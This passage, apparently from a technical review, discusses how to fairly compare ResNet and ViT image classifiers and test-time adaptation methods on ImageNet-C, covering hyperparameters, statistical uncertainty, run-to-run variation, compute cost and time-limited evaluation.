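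Comparing adapted scores across backbones is a cruder mistake. Kojima and colleagues call CFA's 19.8% error, averaged over all severities, the state of the art and compare it with 44.0% for Tent, but CFA ran on BeiT-L/16 and Tent on a ResNet-50. BeiT-L/16 had an error of 24.5% without adaptation, so the backbone accounts for 19.5 points of the 24.2-point gap. When Kojima's group also ran Tent on BeiT-L/16, its error was 22.1%, which is 2.3 points higher than CFA's.

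### Learning rates and limits

Two backbones with the same starting accuracy still can't be compared fairly if the settings suit only one of them. In the SAR study, Tent, EATA and SAR all used a learning rate of 0.00025 on the ResNets and 0.001 on the ViT, with batches of 64. Kojima's group used the same rate, 0.001, for every backbone, but this is four times the rate that Tent's designers chose for ResNet-50.

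The higher learning rate may have reduced the ResNet's accuracy somewhat. On Kojima's ViT-B/16, CFA had a lower error than Tent (43.9% against 50.6%). But on ResNet-50, CFA's error was 58.8%, slightly worse than the 57.4% for Tent in the SAR study, where the unadapted error was the same 82.0%. CFA may suit ViTs better, as its designers intended, or a lower learning rate might have closed the gap on ResNet-50.

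Settings can also differ between methods on the same backbone. In the SAR study, SAR's learning rate for single images was twice Tent's, at 0.00025/16 against 0.00025/32 on the ResNets and 0.001/32 against 0.001/64 on the ViT. The higher rate may be sensible, since SAR skips many images and can take larger steps on the rest. But the single-image results then reflect the difference in learning rate as well as the difference in method.

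Limits on update size don't carry over reliably either. Kojima and colleagues found gradient clipping essential for Tent on a ViT and set the limit at a norm of 1.0. Niu and colleagues found that the same limit didn't prevent collapse on their ViT. The two groups used different ViT baselines and different streams, so both results can be correct.

The ViT results for test-time training (TTT) also call for caution. The SAR study used TTT's original learning rate of 0.001 for the ResNets, but for the ViT it lowered the rate to 0.0001 and attached the extra rotation task at a different depth. TTT's erratic results on the ViT may be due to the architecture, or a method developed on ResNets may need more work before it suits a ViT.

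### Which weights to change

Rusak and colleagues' results favour affine updates for convolutional networks and full updates for ViTs. Kojima and colleagues show that the choice also depends on the loss. They used three methods to adapt an ordinary ViT-B/16 whose error was 61.9% before adaptation. One of these, SHOT-IM, rewards predictions that are confident on each image and varied across the batch.

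| Weights changed | Tent | SHOT-IM | CFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affine parameters of LN | 50.6 | 45.7 | 43.9 |
| Class token only | 59.4 | 59.9 | 58.2 |
| Everything except the classifier | 56.2 | 43.9 | 41.8 |
| All weights | 59.1 | 44.0 | 41.8 |

Updating all of a ViT's weights makes Tent 8.5 points worse but improves SHOT-IM and CFA by about 2 points. Tent only minimizes entropy, which gives the model too little guidance to keep so many weights from drifting. The other two losses resist collapse because SHOT-IM encourages varied predictions and CFA uses stored features of clean images. Whether to update all the weights therefore depends on the loss.

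For their remaining experiments, Kojima's group changed only the LN parameters in every method, to keep the comparison fair. This is Tent's best setting but not CFA's, so if anything the comparison understates CFA's advantage.

The FOA study separates the loss from the choice of weights in a similar way. FOA's loss adds to the entropy a measure of how far the class token's mean and standard deviation at each layer have moved from those of clean images. The extra input tokens contain 3 × 768 = 2,304 numbers, few enough for an evolutionary search, which tries several candidates and needs no gradients. When the search instead tuned the roughly 38,000 affine parameters of a ViT-Base, accuracy fell to 0.1%.

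The table gives average severity-5 accuracies for the ViT when ordinary gradient steps replace the search.

| Weights changed | Entropy only | Entropy and feature statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Affine parameters of LN | 59.6 | 70.5 |
| Extra input tokens | 50.7 | 64.6 |

The better loss adds 11 to 14 points, and tuning the affine parameters instead of the tokens adds 6 to 9. The 70.5% result is higher than FOA's 66.3%, but FOA avoids gradients so it can run on cheap or fixed hardware.

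FOA was designed for ViTs, and its loss carried over to a ResNet better than its method of adapting the input. On the ViT with severity-5 Gaussian noise, FOA reached 61.5% accuracy, compared with 60.3% for Tent and 59.2% for SAR. A ResNet has no tokens to add to, so the researchers used a small convolution to generate a pattern and added it to the image. FOA then reached 22.6% on ResNet-50, behind Tent (29.4%) and SAR (30.7%). The researchers attribute the low score to convolution being local, which makes it hard for an addition to the input to affect the whole network. When they kept FOA's loss but trained the ResNet's affine parameters with gradients, accuracy rose to 33.6%, the best of the group.

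### Choosing settings without test labels

In real use, an adapting model has no labels with which to compare learning rates, so choosing a setting by its accuracy on ImageNet-C gives the method information it would not otherwise have. This practice is common even in careful work. The FOA study used it to choose the main setting for each of two competing methods that need no gradients: LAME, which adjusts the output probabilities, and T3A, which updates the classifier's class prototypes. Both still did poorly, with LAME at 54.1% and T3A at 56.9%, against 55.5% without adaptation. Since the choice favoured FOA's competitors, it doesn't weaken the claim that FOA is better, though the two scores are probably optimistic.

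Tuning a method on the test images biases the comparison in its favour. The gradient-clipping limits in the SAR study were also chosen on the test corruption, shot noise, and clipping still lost to SAR. If researchers tune only their own method this way and leave its competitors at default settings, the bias favours their method. Similarly, a default tuned on ResNet-50 gives the ResNet an advantage over a ViT that uses it unchanged.

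How much tuning matters depends on the hyperparameter. SAR's ρ sets the distance within which it looks for higher entropy. With ρ between 0.03 and 0.1, the ViT's accuracy on shot noise stays between 47.2% and 47.7%, but at 0.01 it drops to 40.3%. FOA's accuracy on Gaussian noise varies by less than a percentage point when the weight of its second loss term changes tenfold. Tent is much more sensitive to its learning rate. Kojima's group found that a large one made Tent fail outright on the ViT, while CFA tolerated the same range of learning rates.

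Rusak and colleagues tuned on the four held-out corruptions instead. This is better than tuning on the test set, but it can still pick a harmful setting, as it did for entropy minimisation on the BigTransfer ResNet-50.

Choosing the setting with the lowest entropy on the test images fails, even though it needs no labels, because a collapsed model has the lowest entropy of any candidate. On a backbone that collapses easily, such as the GN ResNet at severity 5, this rule would tend to select the learning rate that caused the collapse.

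## Designing and reporting a comparison

The purpose of a comparison determines which models researchers have to train, which runs they have to repeat and what they can conclude. Testing whether attention makes a model more robust to noise requires different experiments from choosing between two pretrained models or testing an adaptation method.

### Training both families

Released checkpoints differ in too many ways besides architecture, so researchers who want to measure its effect have to train the models themselves. A convincing study includes two comparisons, one that uses the same recipe for ResNets and ViTs, which may suit one family better, and one that uses the best recipe researchers can find for each, which lets the augmentations differ.

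A comparison also needs more than one shared training recipe, because ResNet-50 led under the light recipe of Tang and colleagues and DeiT-S led under the heavier one of Bai and colleagues. Using one light and one heavy recipe in the same study would show how the ranking depends on the recipe.

Researchers must give both families the same number of trial runs when searching for the best recipes. To choose among recipes, they can set aside some training photographs and apply the held-out corruptions to those. They shouldn't use the ImageNet validation photographs, because ImageNet-C consists of corrupted copies of them.

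Testing several model sizes would show whether one architecture's lead holds as networks grow. Researchers also have to decide whether to match networks by parameter count, computation or clean accuracy, since each can produce different pairings. Including a ResNet with group normalisation would help show how much of any difference between the architectures comes from normalisation.

With two families, three recipes (light, heavy and each family's best), three sizes and three random seeds, the full design takes 54 training runs. Repeating seeds only at the middle size reduces this to 30. If the ViT leads under every recipe and at every size, architecture becomes a plausible explanation. If the lead switches between the families, the recipe has to be stated as part of the conclusion.

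### Comparing released checkpoints

Someone choosing a model to deploy should test the released weights with the preprocessing their publishers specify. A useful check before running the corrupted images is to reproduce each checkpoint's published accuracy on clean ones, because a large shortfall suggests wrong colour scaling or the wrong weights file.

The conclusion should name the checkpoints and claim nothing about attention.

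### Crossing methods with backbones

A test of adaptation methods should run every method on every backbone with the same test stream. Niu and colleagues used the same sequence of images for all their methods on the class-sorted stream. The table shows some of their average accuracies at severity 5.

| Backbone | Unadapted | Tent | MEMO | Tent minus MEMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 GN | 30.6 | 22.0 | 31.3 | −9.3 |
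| ViT-Base LN | 29.9 | 47.3 | 39.1 | +8.2 |
| Average of the two | 30.25 | 34.65 | 35.20 | −0.55 |

The averages suggest that the methods are almost equally good, although each one is far better on one of the backbones. The interaction measures how much the difference between the methods changes from one backbone to the other:

(47.3 − 39.1) − (22.0 − 31.3) = 17.5 points.

It would be 0 if Tent's advantage or disadvantage were the same on both backbones.

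The average also depends on which backbones the researchers include. On the BN ResNet-50, Tent reaches 2.1% and MEMO 24.0%. Including that backbone raises MEMO's average lead over Tent from about half a point to 7.7 points, even though the results on the other two backbones stay the same.

The interaction also depends on severity. At severity 3, Tent beats MEMO by 0.8 points on the GN model and 7.4 on the ViT, so the interaction shrinks to 6.6 points and the ranking no longer reverses between backbones. The ViT's disputed baseline is another reason not to treat the 17.5-point interaction as general.

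A reversal is easier to interpret than a difference in size between two gains. If a method adds 10 points to a weak model and 3 to a strong one, the gains may be equal on the logit scale. A change of scale like this cannot undo a reversal, because the higher accuracy stays higher.

However, a single corruption type can cause a reversal. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) tested adaptation methods on severity-5 images. With no time limit, DeYO beat SAR on ResNet-50 (48.8% against 44.1%), but SAR beat DeYO on ViT-B/16 (63.8% against 61.4%). DeYO was ahead on 13 of the 15 corruption types on the ViT, but it fell to 1.8% on fog, where SAR reached 67.2%. Without fog, DeYO would have led by about 2 points on average. A report should therefore give the interaction for each corruption type as well as for the average.

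The kind of test image can also change the ranking. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 methods on CLIP's ViT-B/16. One of them, ZERO, combines the model's most confident predictions over altered copies of an image. It raised average accuracy by 3.7 points on four ImageNet variants without synthetic corruptions, but lowered it by 2.6 points on ImageNet-C.

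### How precise an accuracy is

An accuracy measured on a sample of photographs would come out slightly different on another sample. For a fixed model with accuracy p on n images, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 0.22 percentage points with 50,000 images and 0.71 with 5,000. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so researchers who look at each score separately can't distinguish 50% from 51% with 5,000 images.

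Fifteen corruption types produce 750,000 images at one severity, but these are not 750,000 independent samples. They show the same 50,000 photographs, and a dog that is hard to recognise in fog is probably also hard to recognise under noise. If accuracy is 50% on every type and r is the average correlation between success on one type and success on another, the standard error of the 15-type average is

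0.22 × √((1 + 14r)/15).

Testing a model on 50,000 images under 15 corruptions at one severity gives 750,000 predictions, but predictions on versions of the same image tend to be right or wrong together. If the correlation r between them were 0, the standard error of a mean accuracy near 50% would be 0.06 percentage points. With r = 0.4 it is 0.15 points, so the 750,000 images provide about as much information as 114,000 independent ones.

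The shared photographs are an advantage when comparing two models, because a hard photograph tends to lower both scores. Suppose two models classify the same 5,000 images. Both are right on 45%, only model A is right on 5%, only model B is right on 6%, and both are wrong on the rest. Their accuracies are 50% and 51%. Only the images on which one succeeds and the other fails affect the difference, so its standard error is

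√((0.05 + 0.06 − 0.01²)/5,000) ≈ 0.47 points.

Treating the two scores as independent would give 1.00 points. The paired calculation makes B's lead just over two standard errors instead of one.

For an average over many corruptions, researchers can estimate the uncertainty by resampling photographs:

1. For each photograph, calculate the share of its corrupted copies that each model classifies correctly, and subtract one share from the other.
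2. Draw 50,000 photographs at random from the 50,000, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
3. Average the differences over the photographs drawn.
4. Repeat the draw and the averaging several thousand times. The middle 95% of the averages gives the confidence interval.

The bootstrap has to resample all corrupted copies of a photograph together. Resampling the 750,000 images separately would treat them as independent and usually make the confidence interval too narrow. The same procedure works for mCE if AlexNet's published errors are kept fixed as the denominators.

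Separate intervals for each corruption type need more caution. Even if two models were equally accurate on all 15 types, on average 0.75 of the fifteen 95% intervals for the difference in accuracy would exclude zero by chance.

### Variation between runs

When a model adapts during testing, its prediction for one photograph depends on the images that came before, because a different order could lead to different weights. Researchers have to rerun the adaptation on several orders to measure this variation, since resampling saved predictions does not capture it.

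On the class-sorted stream at severity 5, Niu and colleagues report that SAR with the ViT had 43.1% accuracy on shot noise, with a standard deviation of 7.4 points across runs. The standard deviation was 7.1 points on snow, between 3 and 4 on Gaussian noise and frost, and at most 0.4 on the other 11 types. The 15-type average varied by only 0.5 points, so reporting only the average would hide most of the instability. On snow, EATA scored 56.5% and SAR 53.6%, a difference well within SAR's variation.

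One run may be enough for some backbones but not for others. Niu and colleagues tested Tent and TTT on Gaussian noise and found that variation between runs was too small to see on a graph for either ResNet but clearly visible for the ViT. Sreeram and colleagues used one random seed throughout and considered seed variation negligible. That assumption may be reasonable for ResNet-50 on shuffled images, but it is weaker for a ViT or a class-sorted stream.

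Methods should receive the same set of orders so that researchers can compare them within each order. If method A scores 40%, 48% and 44% on three orders and method B scores 38%, 45% and 42%, each method's scores have a standard deviation of about 4 points, but A leads B by 2 or 3 points on every order.

Detecting collapse takes more runs because each run either collapses or doesn't. A method that collapses on 20% of orders has a 51% chance of showing no collapse in three runs. A report should list the individual results or count the collapses, since a mean and standard deviation describe such outcomes poorly.

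For claims about architecture, the relevant variation is between training seeds. Picard (2021), in *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, fine-tuned pretrained networks on ImageNet with 50 seeds. Only the new last layer and the batch composition varied between seeds, but the best and worst runs could still differ by about 0.5 percentage points in clean accuracy, which many researchers would consider a publishable improvement.

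Accuracy on corrupted images may vary more between seeds than clean accuracy does. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues (2020) trained 50 ResNet-50s that differed only in their seed. Clean accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. Their tests included ImageNet-C, and they argue that models that look equivalent on clean images can differ in robustness. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that this depends on the corruption type. Among models with similar clean accuracy, accuracy varies substantially on some ImageNet-C types, while on others it follows clean accuracy closely. A seed study that covered only a few types could therefore miss the variation.

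In an extreme case, *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) found a standard deviation of 28.8 points across 10 seeds in certified robustness, which counts the images for which a proof rules out a successful small attack. ImageNet-C measures something else, so its scores may vary by a different amount, but the result is a reason not to infer stable robustness from stable clean accuracy.

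Testing on more photographs doesn't reduce the variation between training seeds. If accuracy on corrupted images had a standard deviation of 0.5 points between seeds, the difference between two architectures would have a standard error of 0.41 points with three seeds per architecture and 0.22 with ten. A comparison of two released checkpoints doesn't need multiple training seeds, because the weights are already fixed.

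### Running cost

Adaptation methods with similar accuracies can have very different running times. Niu and colleagues timed six of them on 50,000 images with severity-5 Gaussian noise, using the GN ResNet-50 and one V100 graphics card. The last column extends their times to all 15 corruption types.

| Method | Time for 50,000 images | Time per image | 15 types at severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 110 seconds | 2.2 ms | 28 minutes |
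| EATA | 114 seconds | 2.3 ms | 29 minutes |
| SAR | 115 seconds | 2.3 ms | 29 minutes |
| TTT | 3,600 seconds | 72 ms | 15 hours |
| MEMO | 55,980 seconds | 1.1 seconds | 9.7 days |
| DDA | 146,220 seconds | 2.9 seconds | 25 days |

MEMO, which makes 64 altered copies of each image, and DDA, which uses a diffusion model, both take more than one second per image on this hardware. SAR was also more accurate than either of them on the class-sorted stream with the GN model.

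Timings depend on the hardware and the code. SAR took only 5% longer than Tent in this test, but Sreeram and colleagues found that it took twice as long as Tent on a BN ResNet-50 with a different graphics card. SAR learns from only a quarter of the noisy images, so in theory it needs fewer gradient calculations than Tent and should be faster. But Sreeram and colleagues point out that with ETA, which uses a similar filter, the software computes gradients for the skipped images anyway.

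Extra computation should also improve accuracy enough to justify using it. Huang and colleagues tested TPT, which adjusts the text prompts that CLIP compares with an image. Using 20 update steps per image instead of one raised accuracy from 52.0% to 56.1% on a test other than ImageNet-C, but took about 15 times as long. With a single step, using more altered copies of each image raised accuracy by a similar 3.8 points.

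A comparison can control for computation by giving each method the same amount. Cha and colleagues did this when they compared two schedules for discarding a ViT's tokens, and where an exact match was impossible, they gave the new schedule slightly less. The new schedule's advantage was 0.28 points on clean images and 1.17 at severity 5, so most of the gain at that severity was specific to corruption.

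### When late predictions lose value

In ordinary tests, the next batch arrives only after the adaptation method has finished with the current one. *Tempora* (Sreeram et al.) simulates three kinds of time pressure. In the first, batches arrive at fixed intervals, and the system loses any it can't process in time. In the second, every prediction counts but loses value with delay. In the third, the method has a fixed total time for adaptation, after which the model stays frozen.

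When batches arrive at fixed intervals, the score is the share of batches the model answers multiplied by its accuracy on them. The table shows the strictest setting, in which batches of 64 arrive about as fast as the unadapted model can process them. AdaBN re-estimates batch normalization statistics with a running average, and NEO subtracts a running mean from the features just before the final layer. SPA trains a model to give consistent predictions for altered copies of an image.

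| Backbone and method | Accuracy without time limit | Time per batch (ms) | Batches answered (%) | Score with fixed intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, unadapted | 18.2 | 38.7 | 100 | 18.2 |
| with AdaBN | 31.7 | 41.1 | 97.2 | 30.8 |
| with ETA | 48.4 | 97.7 | 41.0 | 18.7 |
| with CMF | 49.1 | 160.1 | 25.1 | 11.5 |
| ViT-B/16, unadapted | 55.5 | 98.5 | 100 | 55.5 |
| with NEO | 59.2 | 98.8 | 100 | 59.2 |
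| with ETA | 68.4 | 230.4 | 49.7 | 28.8 |
| with SPA | 70.1 | 588.2 | 18.2 | 12.2 |

The method that is most accurate without a time limit has the lowest score in the table on each backbone. ETA slightly improves on the unadapted ResNet-50 but halves the ViT's score. The unadapted ViT scores 55.5%, so a method that produces predictions for only half the batches would need more than 100% accuracy on them to match it. Adaptation that slightly helps a weak model can therefore be pointless on a strong one.

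CMF regains first place on ResNet-50 when the time between batches is four times as long. Without a time limit, CMF was best on 10 of the 15 corruption types on that network, and ETA was best on none. In 240 timed tests covering 16 settings and all 15 types, ETA came first in 103 and CMF in 29. On the ViT, NEO came first in 81 of 225 timed tests, but in none without a time limit.

When predictions lose value gradually, the score multiplies accuracy by

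1 / (1 + d/(T − λ)),

where λ is the normal processing time, d is the extra delay and T is the total waiting time at which a prediction has lost half its value. For Tent on ResNet-50, λ is 39.9 ms and d is about 57 ms. With T = 50 ms, its predictions keep 15% of their value, and its score falls from 42.9 to 6.5. With T = 1 second, it is 40.5.

Results under a fixed adaptation budget depend partly on an implementation choice, which is whether a method keeps the batch normalization (BN) layers' stored statistics. With one second of extra time per corruption type, most methods that train weights ended near 0.1% accuracy on ResNet-50 once the model was frozen, because they had discarded these statistics and processed too few batches to replace them. When Sreeram and colleagues kept the original statistics in ETA, its accuracy on the brightness corruption rose from 1.6% to 66.5%.

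The main study uses ResNet-50, and further tests cover ViT-B/16 and ResNet-18. The study lists no ResNet with group normalization. Without adaptation, the ViT scores 55.5%, which matches the baseline in the FOA study but not the 29.9% in the SAR study.

The fixed-interval scores can't rank ResNet-50 against the ViT directly, because each backbone has its own interval, 39.9 ms for ResNet-50 and 105.3 ms for the ViT. If batches arrived every 39.9 ms, the unadapted ViT could process about 41% of them and would score roughly 22, below ResNet-50 with AdaBN. At 105.3 ms, ResNet-50 with ETA could process every batch and would score about 48, while the unadapted ViT would score 55.5. Someone choosing between checkpoints for a live system therefore needs to know their speed as well as their accuracy.

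### A results table

The table below lists what a report should contain and what each kind of claim requires.

| Entry | What to record | Architecture | Released checkpoints | Adaptation methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint identifier | library version and full file name | needed | needed | needed |
| Training | recipe, pretraining data, model size | needed | helpful | helpful |
| Preprocessing | resizing, crop, colour scaling | needed | needed | needed |
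| Clean accuracy | same code as the corrupted images | needed | needed | before and after adaptation |
| Unadapted baseline | same files and preprocessing | the main result | the main result | needed for every backbone |
| Corruption types | accuracy on each of the 15 | needed | needed | needed |
| Severities | all five, or the ones tested | all five | those expected in use | at least one mild and one severe |
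| Worst type | its name and accuracy | helpful | needed | needed |
| Averages | all severities, and severity 5 alone | both | both | both, or severity 5 if only that was run |
| Test stream | batch size, mixing, class order, resets | not needed | not needed | needed |
| Tuning data | images used to choose settings | needed for recipes | not needed | needed |
| Uncertainty | paired interval and repeated runs | training seeds | photographs only | stream orders |
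| Cost | time per batch, hardware, memory | computation per image | needed | needed |

Accuracy on the worst corruption type is worth reporting alongside the average. In the class-sorted test, Tent's average accuracy on the ViT was 8 points higher than MEMO's, but its lowest accuracy was 1.4%, compared with 17.4% for MEMO, both on shot noise. Someone who expects grainy images would therefore choose a different method from someone who expects blur.

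The accuracies for the 15 corruption types can go in an appendix or a data file, ideally with the prediction for every image. Other researchers could then calculate paired confidence intervals against their own models without rerunning the original models. For a model that adapts during testing, the file should also include the order of the images and a separate set of predictions for each run.
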